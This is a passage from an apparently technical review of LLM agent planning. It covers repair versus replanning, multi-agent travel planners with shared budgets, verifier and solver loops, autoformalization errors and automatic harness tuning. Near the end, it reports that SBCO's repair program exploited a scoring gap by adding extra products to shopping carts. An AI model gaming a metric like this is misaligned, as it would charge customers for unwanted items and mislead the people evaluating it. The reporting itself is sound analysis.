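The central result is that the agent's best choice depends on whether the damage to the plan is deeper than a single threshold. If the damage is shallower, the agent should repair the plan. If it is deeper, the agent should replan when a fresh plan is better than stopping, and otherwise abandon the task. When the penalty for changing the existing plan is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every depth.

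For an example, take Tewari's illustrative settings, with 30 actions remaining:

*V* = 40, *W* = 20, *c*ᴾ = 3, δᴾ = 0.8, *c*ᴿ(*d*) = 6*d*^1.2, Δ(*d*) = 8*d*^1.5, δᴿ(*d*) = 0.25*d*

The table shows what repair and replanning are worth when nobody relies on the old plan, and when each change costs 0.25.

| Actions affected | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Replan, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
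| 6 of 30 | **38.4** | 37.0 | **38.0** | 31.0 |
| 15 of 30 | 34.6 | **37.0** | **33.6** | 31.0 |
| 24 of 30 | 29.7 | **37.0** | 28.2 | **31.0** |

With no stability penalty, the agent should repair the plan if up to 9 actions are affected and replan if 10 or more are. With a penalty of 0.25, it should repair the plan if up to 19 are affected. Once the penalty reaches about 0.67, it should never replan. If handing the task to a person were worth 32 instead of 20, an agent facing the higher penalty should still repair the plan when 6 or 15 actions are affected, but hand the task over when 24 are.

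The threshold also depends on how connected the plan's actions are. Suppose one of the 30 actions, chosen at random, breaks. If they form a single chain, in which each depends on the one before, the break affects an average of 15.5 actions, including the broken one. If they form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. An agent with a more connected plan should therefore be more willing to start again.

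This way of counting misses some kinds of coupling. It follows dependencies only forwards, from an action to those that need its results. In the day trip, the change to the museum's hours forced the traveller to move lunch, which came earlier and didn't depend on the museum. A shared budget can also force changes to earlier actions. The count can therefore be too low when constraints tie decisions together in both directions, although Tewari treats it as an upper limit on the damage.

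The theory implies that as the effort of replanning approaches zero, an agent that gives no weight to stability should make a new plan after almost every disturbance. That may be best for the plan, but not for the people who approved the old one or made bookings around it. Language models make replanning easy, so developers who want an agent to keep its commitments have to add a penalty for changing them.

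Tewari did not test the theory on real agents. A program checked the mathematics on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no violations, which supports the derivations but not the assumptions. Tewari also compares the theory with the results of Yuan and colleagues, without fitting any of the theory's values to their data. In most of their comparisons, replanning did about as well as IPyHOPPER or slightly worse. It did better only with Gemini on trips with several disruptions, which would fit the theory if those trips had deeper damage.

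That is weak support. The damage wasn't very deep, since most of those trips could be mended by replacing two or three items, and IPyHOPPER's 12 timeouts outnumber the eight trips that separated the two methods. A proper test would vary the depth of the damage on the same trip and measure how much worse a repaired plan is than a new one. Tewari says developers can estimate that difference only by occasionally running both methods on the same disruption.

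## Do several agents keep a shared plan consistent?

In the setups discussed so far, one agent holds the whole plan, and its searches, prices and rejected options all stay in a single text. If it makes 15 tool calls for each day of a seven-day trip, it has about 100 results to read by the time it plans the last evening. Developers can instead give each day to a separate agent, which then has at most 15 results to read. The agents can also work at the same time.

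An agent can check only the decisions it can see. When a global constraint covers decisions made by different agents, the plan can fail even if each agent does its own part correctly.

### Three days under one budget

Suppose a traveller has 500 euros for a three-day trip, and three agents each plan one day.

| Agent | Cost of its day | The check it can make | Trip total, which no agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
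| Day 1 | 180 | 180 ≤ 500 | 180 |
| Day 2 | 180 | 180 ≤ 500 | 360 |
| Day 3 | 180 | 180 ≤ 500 | 540 |

Every check passes, but the trip is 40 euros over the limit. A cheaper plan for any one day would fix this, so no single day contains the mistake.

Two agents may also choose the same restaurant, or one may end its day in a city where the next agent's day doesn't begin. If three agents share 12 decisions equally, only 18 of the 66 pairs of decisions fall within one agent's part. The other 48 are split between two agents, so no agent could detect a conflict in them alone, though many pairs have no constraint between them.

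One remedy is to divide the limit as well and give each agent 166 euros. The total then stays under 500, but fixed shares can rule out trips that fit the budget. If a flight makes the first day cost at least 250 euros and the other two days can cost 100 each, the trip can be done for 450, but the first agent would report that no plan fits its share. Costs are also uneven on TravelPlanner. *HiMAP-Travel* reports that the days of departure and return typically take 40–50% of the budget, whereas equal shares on a seven-day trip would give those two days 29%.

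### Day planners with a shared record

HiMAP-Travel, from March 2026, treats each day's share as a suggestion and enforces the total with ordinary code outside all the agents.

1. A coordinator reads the request and gives each day a city, a role such as departure or full stay, and a suggested budget.
2. A separate agent plans each day, with up to three working at once. None of them sees the others' reasoning.
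3. When an agent submits its day, a program compares it with a shared record of the money spent, the restaurants and attractions already taken, and the type of transport between cities. The program handles one submission at a time, so two agents can't both spend the last 100 euros.
4. If the day would break a limit, the program rejects it and names the problem. Otherwise it adds the day to the record.
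5. An agent that can't find a valid day reports the type of problem and the size of any shortfall. The program restores the record to its state at the start of the round, and the coordinator revises the assignments. The researchers call this bargaining and allow three rounds.

In the example, the recorded total would reach 180 euros after the first day and 360 after the second. The program would reject the third day's plan, and the agent for that day would have to find one for 140. If the cheapest valid plan for each day costs 160, the third agent would report a shortfall of 20, and the coordinator would start again with lower suggestions, perhaps 165 for each day.

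The trip became impossible earlier, when the second agent spent 180. The program accepted that day because 360 is less than 500, so it tested whether the partial plan was consistent and not whether the agents could complete it. A simple form of looking ahead would accept a day only if

money spent + cost of this day + cheapest cost of every open day ≤ total budget.

For the second day this gives 180 + 180 + 160 = 520, so the program would reject that day's plan immediately. The agent would then need a 160-euro plan, which would bring the trip to exactly 500 euros. In practice, though, nobody knows the lowest cost of an open day until an agent has searched for it.

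The system's backtracking is also coarse. Each new round discards every day's plan, even those unrelated to the shortfall, so it is closer to restarting with advice than to backjumping. The system assumes that agents can release their reservations at no cost.

All the day planners succeeded in the first round 89% of the time, but only about 53% of finished itineraries were valid. If both figures cover a similar mix of trips, at least a third of all trips passed the first round with an error that no agent had reported. The shared record doesn't cover routes, timing, cuisines, room types or minimum hotel stays, so the agents have to get those right themselves.

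### Is the gain due to having more agents?

The researchers removed parts of the system and tested each version on 180 TravelPlanner requests. They also tested DeepTravel, a single agent that plans the days in order.

| Version | Valid itineraries |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% |
| Without bargaining | 48.9% |
| Without parallel planning | 45.6% |
| Without the shared record | 43.2% |
| Without the coordinator | 39.8% |
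| One agent (DeepTravel) | 45.6% |

The team and DeepTravel, a single agent, used similar amounts of computation. Both systems used Qwen3-8B, with the same training method, training requests, search tools and total limit on tool calls. On seven-day trips, the team produced about 14,200 tokens and used 210 seconds of computing time, while DeepTravel produced 12,300 tokens and used 190 seconds. The team finished in 72 seconds because its agents worked in parallel.

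On a separate set of 1,000 requests, the team averaged 52.7% and the single agent 44.0%. The single agent's results ranged from 32.5% to 50.4% over four runs with different random seeds, so its best run came close to the team's average.

Without the shared record, the team did no better than the single agent, so adding agents was not enough to produce this gain. Dividing the trip among agents also creates some of the errors that the record prevents. Without the record, the team's violation rate for the variety rules rose from 8% to 34%. The single agent repeated venues in 0.6% of itineraries by one of the researchers' counts and 8.7% by another.

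The most useful additional test would be a single agent with the same record. A program could keep a running total and reject repeated restaurants for one agent too, but only the team had that help. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the trip among agents. The version without parallel planning might have helped answer this, but its score equals DeepTravel's to one decimal place, so it may be the same system under another name.

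The researchers' explanation is that a single agent loses track of the budget as its text grows. On five-day trips, DeepTravel was within budget 98% of the time on the first day and 42% on the fifth, while the team was within budget 91% of the time on the fifth. If these figures measure total spending up to each day, some of the decline comes from the measure itself, because an agent that overspends evenly from the start would be within budget on the first day and over it by the fifth, even if it never forgot the limit. Showing the single agent a running total would test the explanation more directly.

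### Dividing the work instead of the plan

ATLAS (Choi and colleagues, September 2025) has several agents, but a single planner writes the whole itinerary, which avoids conflicts between parts written by different planners. The other agents gather the options, list the constraints, check the plan and suggest further searches. They are all language models, so the checker can accept an invalid plan.

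The checker checks each set of search results up to three times. If it judges that the options found so far cannot satisfy the task, or if it runs out of checks, an adviser works out what is missing and the search agent looks for it. This can happen up to ten more times.

Choi and colleagues added these steps one at a time with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 180 requests.

| Version | Valid itineraries |
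|---|---|
| Search, then plan, with no checks | 17.8% |
| One check | 29.4% |
| Three checks | 31.1% |
| Five checks | 32.2% |
| Three checks per search, one further search | 40.6% |
| Three checks per search, five further searches | 44.4% |

The first check raised the score by almost 12 points, and four more checks added less than 3. One more search then added over 9. Many of the plans that still failed after the checks must have done so because the planner didn't have the right options, which revision couldn't fix.

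The list of constraints mattered about as much. Removing the agent that writes it lowered the full system's score from 44.4% to 30.0%. When the researchers added two of the benchmark's less obvious rules to the list (no visiting the same restaurant twice, and no mixing flights with driving one's own car), the score rose to 59.4%, cutting the full system's failures by more than a quarter.

One of their examples shows how information can go missing between agents. A traveller wants to spend three days in Baltimore, starting from Pittsburgh. The search agent finds the drive to Baltimore but doesn't look up the drive back. The agent that lists constraints assumes a return drive at the same price and records a round-trip cost of 40 dollars. The planner assumes one too. The checker rejects the assumption and declares the task unsatisfiable.

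The adviser then suggests looking for flights in both directions, and the planner switches to flying. In the original plan, the traveller visited the harbour and had lunch on the first day. In the new one, the flight lands at 17:49 and only dinner is left. Looking up the return drive might have saved the original day. "Unsatisfiable" here meant that a fact was missing, and the system replaced a part of the plan that may have been fine.

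Choi and colleagues did not compare ATLAS with a single agent given equal computation. On seven-day trips, ATLAS wrote a median of about 24,100 tokens, while the ReAct agent wrote 1,800 and produced valid itineraries for 20.6% of requests. Extra text alone doesn't explain ATLAS's better results, because EvoAgent, another multi-agent method, wrote 22,900 tokens and scored only 12.2%. But a single agent with the same list of constraints, number of checks and chance to search again might have done as well.

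The researchers also tested ATLAS with live web searches. Its first plans were valid 26.1% of the time, compared with 21.1% for ReAct. The researchers then told each system which constraints its plan had broken. After two rounds of feedback, ATLAS reached 83.9% and ReAct 58.9%. Most of ATLAS's advantage appeared only after the systems received accurate outside feedback.

### Reversing another agent's bookings

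When agents make real bookings, a conflict can appear after one of them has finished. Suppose one agent books a flight, another books a hotel, and the airline then cancels the flight. Unless something links the two bookings, the hotel reservation stays in place even though the traveller no longer has a flight there.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, a method Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987, to keep a shared plan consistent. A saga divides a long job into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and pairs each step with a compensating action, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

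In their main example, a traveller goes from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back on a budget of 5,000 dollars.

| Step | Booking | Must fit with |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Flight to Berlin | The travel dates |
| *T*₂ | Berlin hotel | The flight's arrival |
| *T*₃ | Train to Cologne | Checkout from the Berlin hotel |
| *T*₄ | Cologne hotel | The train's arrival |
| *T*₅ | Flight home | Checkout from the Cologne hotel |

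If the Cologne hotel booking fails, a basic saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, even if another hotel in Cologne has a room. To avoid unnecessary cancellations, SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, and uses those links to look for the smallest set of bookings that the failure affects. This applies dependency-directed backtracking to actions in the world.

A separate validation agent inspects each result before the system commits it and each message before other agents receive it. It might check that the hotel dates cover the whole stay or that the total is below $5,000. If a check fails, the agent can reject the result and start the compensating actions.

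Language models write much of this machinery, including the dependency links and the code for the compensating actions. Chang and Geng leave formal verification of that code to future work. A missing link could leave a useless booking in place, and a faulty compensating action could cancel the wrong booking.

A compensating action often costs money, although Chang and Geng describe a cancelled booking's budget as restored. If cancelling the Berlin hotel costs 80 dollars, only 4,920 dollars remain for the next attempt. A trip that was barely affordable before the first booking could be unaffordable after the cancellation, so the shared budget record has to include the fees.

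### Two guards and an unattended oven

Chang and Geng illustrate the system with four planning problems, which they gave to models available in March 2025. In one, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner for 18:00. Sarah is cooking, and someone has to stay at home while the oven is on. The father, who was going to pick up Emily from the airport, learns that his own flight will land three hours late. In its revised plan, Claude 3.7 sends Sarah to the airport instead, leaves the oven unattended and moves dinner to 18:30.

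SagaLLM uses two validation agents for this problem, one for travel and one for food, and keeps each agent's text under 1,000 tokens so that it doesn't overlook anything. But the travel agent tracks where Sarah is, while the rule about the oven is part of the cooking, so neither agent can detect the mistake about the oven unless it also receives the other's facts. Dividing the checking can therefore hide the same kinds of error as dividing the planning.

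In another problem, Pat leaves Boston airport at 12:50 with two wedding guests. At 13:00, an accident triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan has Pat setting out for the airport at 13:05, although Pat has already been there, and brings the guests to the wedding almost an hour late for the photographs. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of completed actions to prevent this kind of mistake. It then adjusts only the rest of the journey:

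new journey time = time elapsed + *M* × (planned time − time elapsed),

where *M* is how many times longer the affected part now takes. If Pat is driving straight to the wedding, which normally takes 40 minutes, the journey now takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. Pat arrives at 14:30, half an hour before the photographs.

Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handles the alert correctly, but they also call the schedule from OpenAI's o1 feasible, and it has Pat arriving at 14:30 too. Their examples give good reason to keep a log. However, they report no success rates and don't test the system with parts removed, so it's unclear how often the system works or whether the separate agents contribute anything. A single agent that reads the same log before replanning might also avoid sending Pat to the airport twice.

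### What messages between agents can lose

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) ask whether a team can ever make better decisions than one decision maker with the same information. The results here are from the March 2026 version.

In their model, *Y* is the correct answer and *E* is all the outside evidence that reaches any agent, such as the user's request and the results of tool calls. The agents pass messages forward without loops, and the last one chooses an action *A*. The loss ℓ(*A*, *Y*) measures how bad that action is. The lowest average loss that anyone could achieve with the evidence is

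*V*(*E*) = the lowest average of ℓ(δ(*E*), *Y*) over all decision rules δ.

Ao and colleagues prove that no team can do better than this:

average of ℓ(*A*, *Y*) ≥ *V*(*E*).

The proof uses the fact that the team's action depends only on the evidence and on random choices that carry no further information about the answer. A single decision maker with all the evidence could therefore imitate every step the team takes, so the best decision rule for that decision maker does at least as well as the team.

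They also calculate how much a team loses if its last agent sees only a message *M* instead of the evidence. Suppose the agent has to give a probability for each possible answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Then

*V*(*M*) − *V*(*E*) = *I*(*Y*; *E* | *M*).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much more someone who already had the message could learn about the answer from the evidence. In a chain of agents, the losses from each message add up.

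In the earlier example of a three-day trip, a coordinator might have to judge whether the total cost is within 500 euros, which is true of half of all such trips. If each agent sends the cost of its day, the coordinator can add the costs and be certain. If each agent sends only "my day costs less than 500", which is always true, the coordinator learns nothing and can only put the probability at 50%. The messages have lost the one bit of information that would settle the question, and more discussion can't recover it unless someone goes back to the prices.

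Ao and colleagues tested the effect of such losses on 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. In a chain of agents, only the first saw the question, and it was told to analyse the question without answering it. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell to 43.5% with three agents and to 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

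The form of the message also mattered. In a smaller test with 50 questions, a three-agent chain scored 75.2% when it passed on probabilities and 58.1% when it passed on prose. These conditions are harsh, since a developer can usually let the last agent reread the original request. The questions were also not planning tasks.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the single decision maker receives everything that any member of the team receives and makes perfect use of it, however much search that takes. The second assumption is much stronger for planning, because a language model can have every price and opening hour and still fail to find the one combination that works. GPT-5.2 failed in this way on most of the WorldTravel tasks where it had all the information.

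The theorem implies that rereading the same evidence can't improve an ideal decision. A real model could still plan better when it has less to read, or when a second agent checks its work. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far from ideal, gained more than 35 points on Blocksworld by checking its own plans.

The model also treats each agent's outside information as given, so it leaves out cases where an agent chooses its next search because of what another agent reported. ATLAS made some of its largest gains this way. Under Ao and colleagues' theory, those gains would count as the result of new information, not teamwork.

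For this reason, Ao and colleagues recommend giving teams and single agents the same outside information and the same limit on what reaches the final decision when comparing them. They also cite studies in which simpler single agents matched teams at lower cost.

By their account, the shared record in HiMAP-Travel adds no outside information because it only totals costs that the agents themselves submitted, so an ideal planner would gain nothing from it. Real planners gain from it because it gives agents an exact total they would otherwise never see, and because a program does the sum correctly. A single agent doesn't need the total shared with it, but it could still benefit from having a program calculate it.

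## How much do external checkers, solvers and better agent software help?

If a language model can't reliably check its own plans, a developer can use an ordinary program to test them, use a solver to do the searching, or improve the harness (the prompts, tools and workflow around the model). Each approach has raised whole-plan accuracy by tens of percentage points in some tests, mostly with models from 2024 or smaller models from 2026.

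### The model proposes and a program checks

Stechly and colleagues recommended LLM-Modulo, which pairs a language model with sound verifiers. Their group at Arizona State University described the design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that works as follows.

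1. The model receives the request, the available data and some worked examples, and writes a complete plan.
2. A format checker tests whether other programs can read the plan.
3. Several verifiers test the plan, each against its own constraints.
4. If any verifier objects, a controller combines the objections into one message and sends it to the model with the request and the failed plan.
5. The loop ends when every verifier accepts a plan, or after ten rounds.

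In one example, GPT-4o-mini planned three days in Myrtle Beach. The model then received feedback that the accommodation broke the minimum-nights rule and that the third day's breakfast was not in the data.

The loop raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 8.3% to 23.9% on TravelPlanner, from 3.4% to 40.0% on planning routes through several cities, and from 56.1% to 83.3% on finding meeting times that suit everyone. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) then tried o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on harder tasks.

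| Task | Alone | In the loop | Rounds | Most that fresh attempts allow | Cost alone | Cost in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% | $43 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% | $27 | $56 |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% | $68 | $432 |
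| Routes through ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% | $131 | $535 |

The fifth column, calculated from the other figures, shows what the model would achieve if it ignored the criticism and made an independent attempt each round, with a program picking out any valid plan. The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so independent attempts would solve fewer, which makes the figure an upper limit. On Blocksworld, the loop did far better than this limit, so the criticism must have helped. It probably helped on the two travel tasks as well, since the loop reached the limit and independent attempts would normally fall short of it. The Sokoban and colouring results don't show whether the criticism helped.

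A cheaper model given more rounds can beat a stronger one. On the calendar task, o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 rounds scored 97% for $2.48. Where a conventional planner exists, it can beat both. Fast Downward solved all 600 of the easier Blocksworld tasks in an average of 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds and solved 97.8%.

Gundawar and colleagues also tried removing options that a verifier had ruled out, such as a hotel with a seven-night minimum when the traveller is staying for five. Forward checking removes values in a similar way. The change raised GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini gained less than one percentage point.

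### What the verifiers guarantee

If the verifiers are sound, the loop never returns a plan that breaks a constraint they test. It may return no plan, because the model has to propose a valid one first. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* reports that accuracy reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds but only about 10% on the version with misleading names. If the rounds run out without a valid plan, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the model failed to find a solution.

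The guarantee also covers only the constraints that the verifiers check. If a developer writes verifiers for the day trip's opening hours, train and overlaps but forgets the 30-minute transfers, the loop could accept lunch from 12:30 to 13:30 followed by museum entry at 13:30.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they come with their own scoring code, which Gundawar and colleagues used for their verifiers. Even so, the verifier for a task about meeting as many friends as possible looks incomplete. It checks only whether each planned meeting can happen, so it would accept a schedule that needlessly leaves someone out.

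Models can help write the verifiers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote some that worked as well as the benchmark's own after small fixes to their syntax and function calls. However, it had a description of what each verifier should test, and a developer working with a real traveller may not know everything that needs testing.

### Handing the search to a solver

In LLM-Modulo the model still does the searching, by guessing. The alternative is to have it state the problem formally and leave the search to a solver. One common kind handles satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). It looks for values that make a set of logical statements true, where the statements can include arithmetic. For the museum and gallery visits in the day trip, with starting times *M* and *G* in hours, three of the statements are:

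| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| The museum has two entry slots | *M* = 10 or *M* = 13.5 |
| The gallery visit fits the opening hours | 9 ≤ *G* ≤ 11.5 |
| One visit and the transfer end before the other visit begins | *M* + 2.5 ≤ *G* or *G* + 2 ≤ *M* |

One part of the solver chooses between the alternatives joined by "or", and another checks the arithmetic. If the first part tries *M* = 10, the last constraint requires *G* to be at least 12.5 or at most 8. Both contradict the gallery's hours, so the solver records that the 10:00 slot can't work and doesn't try it again. With *M* = 13.5, any gallery start from 9:00 to 11:30 satisfies all three constraints.

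Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had language models write such constraints for TravelPlanner. The model first lists, in English, the steps needed to express the request. For a five-day trip to two cities, one step sets the first journey on the first day, the last on the fifth, and the other in between. The model then turns each step into code that fetches data and adds constraints, and the SMT solver Z3 looks for a plan.

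The solver-based system produced valid plans for 93.9% of 1,000 test requests with Claude 3 Opus, 90.2% with GPT-4 and 67.8% with Mistral Large. On a separate set of 180 requests, it scored 93.3% with either Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4. On their own, GPT-4 scored 4.4% and o1-preview 10.0% on those 180 requests, although both had all the data they needed.

Much of the gain comes from the solver's search, but some comes from expert help in stating the problem, because the researchers gave the model worked examples of almost every type of constraint in the benchmark. But the method also worked on four other tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Given one travel example and a short description of each new task, GPT-4o wrote code that found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases.

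The solver usually took under a minute, but 1.3% of the requests hit the 30-minute limit.

### Learning what to change from a conflict

When no plan exists, a solver can return a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied at once. The set is minimal if removing any one constraint would make the rest satisfiable.

In the day trip with the museum fixed at 10:00 and lunch at 12:30, one minimal set of conflicting constraints contains the 10:00 slot, the gallery's opening hours and the transfer rule between the museum and the gallery. Lunch isn't in the set, so an agent that reads it can rule out moving lunch as a way to resolve this conflict.

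A plan may have more than one conflict. If the agent frees the museum's time but keeps lunch at 12:30, the solver again finds no valid schedule. Lunch rules out the 13:30 slot, which leaves only 10:00, and the gallery doesn't fit. The agent has to make the second repair before the day works.

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) uses conflicting sets in this way to plan production in a modular factory. A formal model describes what each machine can do, and existing software turns it into an SMT problem. If the solver finds a conflict, GPT-4o reads the minimal set, works out the cause and proposes a change. After the user approves the change, another agent updates the formal model and the solver runs again.

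One request in a test of the full repair cycle asked for a depth of 2 mm, but the drilling module works between 5 and 10 mm. It also named station 15, which the available equipment doesn't serve. The second conflict appeared only after the first repair. All five cases that tested this cycle ended with a valid plan in each of five runs.

A valid plan was not always the one the user wanted. When the request named the wrong station, the best repair was to send the part to station 7, which the conveyor can reach. In two of five runs, the model instead proposed station 3, where the part already was. That removed the contradiction, but the planner then left out the transport step. Raising the depth to 5 mm also makes the request feasible, but it changes the product. A conflicting set narrows down what could change, but the approval step still matters because someone has to decide what the user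 is willing to give up.

Hao and colleagues tested the conflicting sets on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips, with simulated users who refused certain changes, such as a higher budget. Their system turned an average of 78.6% of the requests into solvable ones that the user accepted within ten rounds. Without the conflicting sets, the average fell to 63.7%. Without the solver, it was 25.2%, but that version had only one round, so the comparison exaggerates the solver's contribution.

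### A correct answer to the wrong problem

A solver works only from the constraints it receives. If the model mistranslates the request, the solver can return a correct solution to a different problem, and its output won't show the mistake.

This happened in the TravelPlanner tests. With Mistral Large, the system delivered plans for 72.2% of the 180 requests, and about one in thirteen of those plans was wrong. Z3 doesn't return solutions that break its constraints, so the errors were presumably in what the model had written.

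*U-Define* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A user required that a cook get at least one snack during cooking. The correct formula is true only if the cook gets a snack at some moment while cooking is under way. The model wrote a formula that is true if the cook gets a snack at any moment, so a snack after the meal would count.

Larger translations can look complete but lose most of the problem. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), translations into a version of the planning language PDDL matched 99% of the actions but only 10% of the dependencies between them and 1% of the goals. Translations into a scheduling format did better, partly because that format states durations and ordering directly, so the model has less to invent.

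Evidence on how common these errors are is mixed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that models usually get the grammar of a formal language right but often miss the meaning. It found no study with a rate of such errors below 10% on open-ended tasks. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that current models routinely translate goals for video-game tests correctly, apart from some subtle errors. But Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, point out that benchmark descriptions often match the formal version line by line, which real requests seldom do. Translations became less reliable when a short description expanded into a very large formal problem. Having the model write a program that generates the formal problem improved the translations.

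Asking the user to clarify ambiguous requests, or breaking a request into parts, reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The developer can also reduce how much the model has to translate.

### Search compared with plans written by the model

Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, take the last approach. Ordinary code builds most of the formal problem from descriptions of the agent's tools, including each tool's required inputs and its outputs. The model only turns the request into goals.

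Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. Each forecast needs coordinates and a date, which other tools supply. The planner doesn't have these values in advance, so it tracks only whether some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to. It finds a five-step plan with one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. While carrying out the plan, the model adds a lookup for the second city and another for the second date, and a program checks that the rest of the plan still works.

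To measure what the search contributes, the researchers replaced it with a model that received the same formal problem and wrote the plan itself, with one chance to correct an invalid plan. They compared the two on five measures from four tool-use benchmarks.

| Model | Advantage of search over model-written plans |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B | 4.4 to 16.8 points |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.1 to 4.8 points |

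With GPT-5 mini, the difference was statistically clear on only one of the five measures, so a stronger model can apparently do most of this ordering itself.

Even with the weakest model, a simpler program that worked backwards from the goals did about as well as full search, except on tasks where one action can undo what another needs, such as switching off the mobile connection before sending a message. On those tasks, full search scored 8.9 points higher.

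These benchmarks test whether an agent makes its calls in a workable order. The plans contain no prices or times, so the planner couldn't detect an over-budget trip or overlapping visits. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about tightly coupled itineraries.

### Running a tree search around the model

A harness can also make the model search more systematically without translating the task into a formal language. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, the model proposes several ways to extend a partial plan and rates each one. An ordinary program keeps the ones the model rated most promising, asks the model to extend them, and can backtrack to another branch if one fails.

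Searching over partial plans can take a lot of computation. Suppose a plan has ten decisions, and the program keeps the five best partial plans after each. If the model proposes five extensions of a partial plan in one call and rates each extension in a separate call, the first decision takes 6 calls and each later one takes 30. The search takes 276 calls in total, while the model could write a plan in one.

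The ratings may also be poor, because the hard part of these tasks is judging whether a partial plan can still be completed. In the comparison by Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, three of the four models solved fewer tasks with Tree of Thoughts than when they wrote the plan immediately.

Tree search works better with a reliable checker. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose several answers at each step of a calendar problem, forming a tree, and used a program to test every answer. Accuracy after ten rounds rose from 61.6% with a single chain to 87.4% with the tree. But the tree also allowed many more guesses. With two answers per prompt, ten rounds can produce 2,046 candidates, compared with ten in a single chain.

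### Rewriting the harness automatically

Developers usually improve a harness by hand. HGM-Dual, the method that Paul and colleagues applied to DeepPlanning, automates this. GPT-5.4 repeatedly edited the software around the agent's model, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini at high reasoning effort, which stayed unchanged.

1. The method selects an existing version of the harness, favouring those whose descendants have done well.
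2. GPT-5.4 receives its code, examples of its failures, and a summary of what earlier edits changed and whether they helped.
3. It writes one version with a general improvement and two that each target one of the most frequent errors.
4. The method tests all three and keeps the best.

The search stopped after the agents had written 4,000 plans. For the travel task, that many plans would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000 at the published prices, not counting the editor.

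Scores rose from 25.0% to 64.4% on travel and from 50.8% to 66.7% on shopping, across both the tuning tasks and unseen ones. The improvement on travel wasn't limited to the tasks used for tuning. On the 60 unseen travel tasks, the share of plans with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6%.

Most scheduling and structure errors disappeared on the unseen trips, and broken routes fell from 16.7% of plans to 1.7%. These are all global failures. On unseen shopping tasks, products that lacked a requested feature fell from 24.2% to 10.8%.

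The published examples of the editor's additions come from intermediate versions. For travel, the editor wrote a tool that reads the train or flight results, filters and sorts them, and recommends one option. It also added a rule that the plan must list the chosen transport on every day with a transfer. For shopping, it added a planning checklist and a second stage in which the model receives the current contents of the cart and reviews them against another checklist.

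None of these additions explains the gains by itself. The agent used the transport tool on all 60 trips recorded for one version, of which 26 succeeded and 34 failed.

### Learning verifiers for a faulty plan

*SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026), from the same Samsung group, describes a related system whose harness is built around checking. A language model wrote a verifier program for each type of constraint and tested it on plans that the benchmark had already scored. The system kept the reliable verifiers, then learned a procedure for repairing the faults they found. It also used GPT-5.4-mini, but each paper reports results for its own plain agent.

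| System | Travel, partial score | Travel, fully correct | Shopping, partial score | Shopping, fully correct | Plans written during tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent (Paul) | 76.5 | 25.0% | 81.9 | 50.8% | None |
| HGM-Dual | 87.8 | 64.4% | 89.2 | 66.7% | 4,000 for each kind |
| Plain agent (Kulkarni) | 76 | 28% | 83 | 50% | None |
| SBCO | 84 | 30% | 94 | 79% | 733 travel, 989 shopping |

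SBCO needed far fewer trial plans, but it barely increased the number of fully correct trips. It can repair several faults in a plan and still leave the one that makes it invalid. Its verifiers worked perfectly for the total budget, the highest-rated hotel and the cheapest direct train. They failed completely for the restaurant closest to an attraction, and caught only 17% of unreasonable transfer times.

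That may not be the whole explanation. In Paul and colleagues' study, another automatically edited harness had a partial travel score of 84.1, almost the same as SBCO's, but planned 56.3% of trips fully correctly. Errors may have been concentrated in fewer plans, or the two studies may have scored the plans differently.

The shopping gain also needs caution because SBCO's repair program adds missing products to the cart but never removes any. The partial score that shaped this behaviour doesn't penalise extra items, though a real customer would have to pay for them. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the missing penalty as a gap in the scoring that the optimiser exploited.

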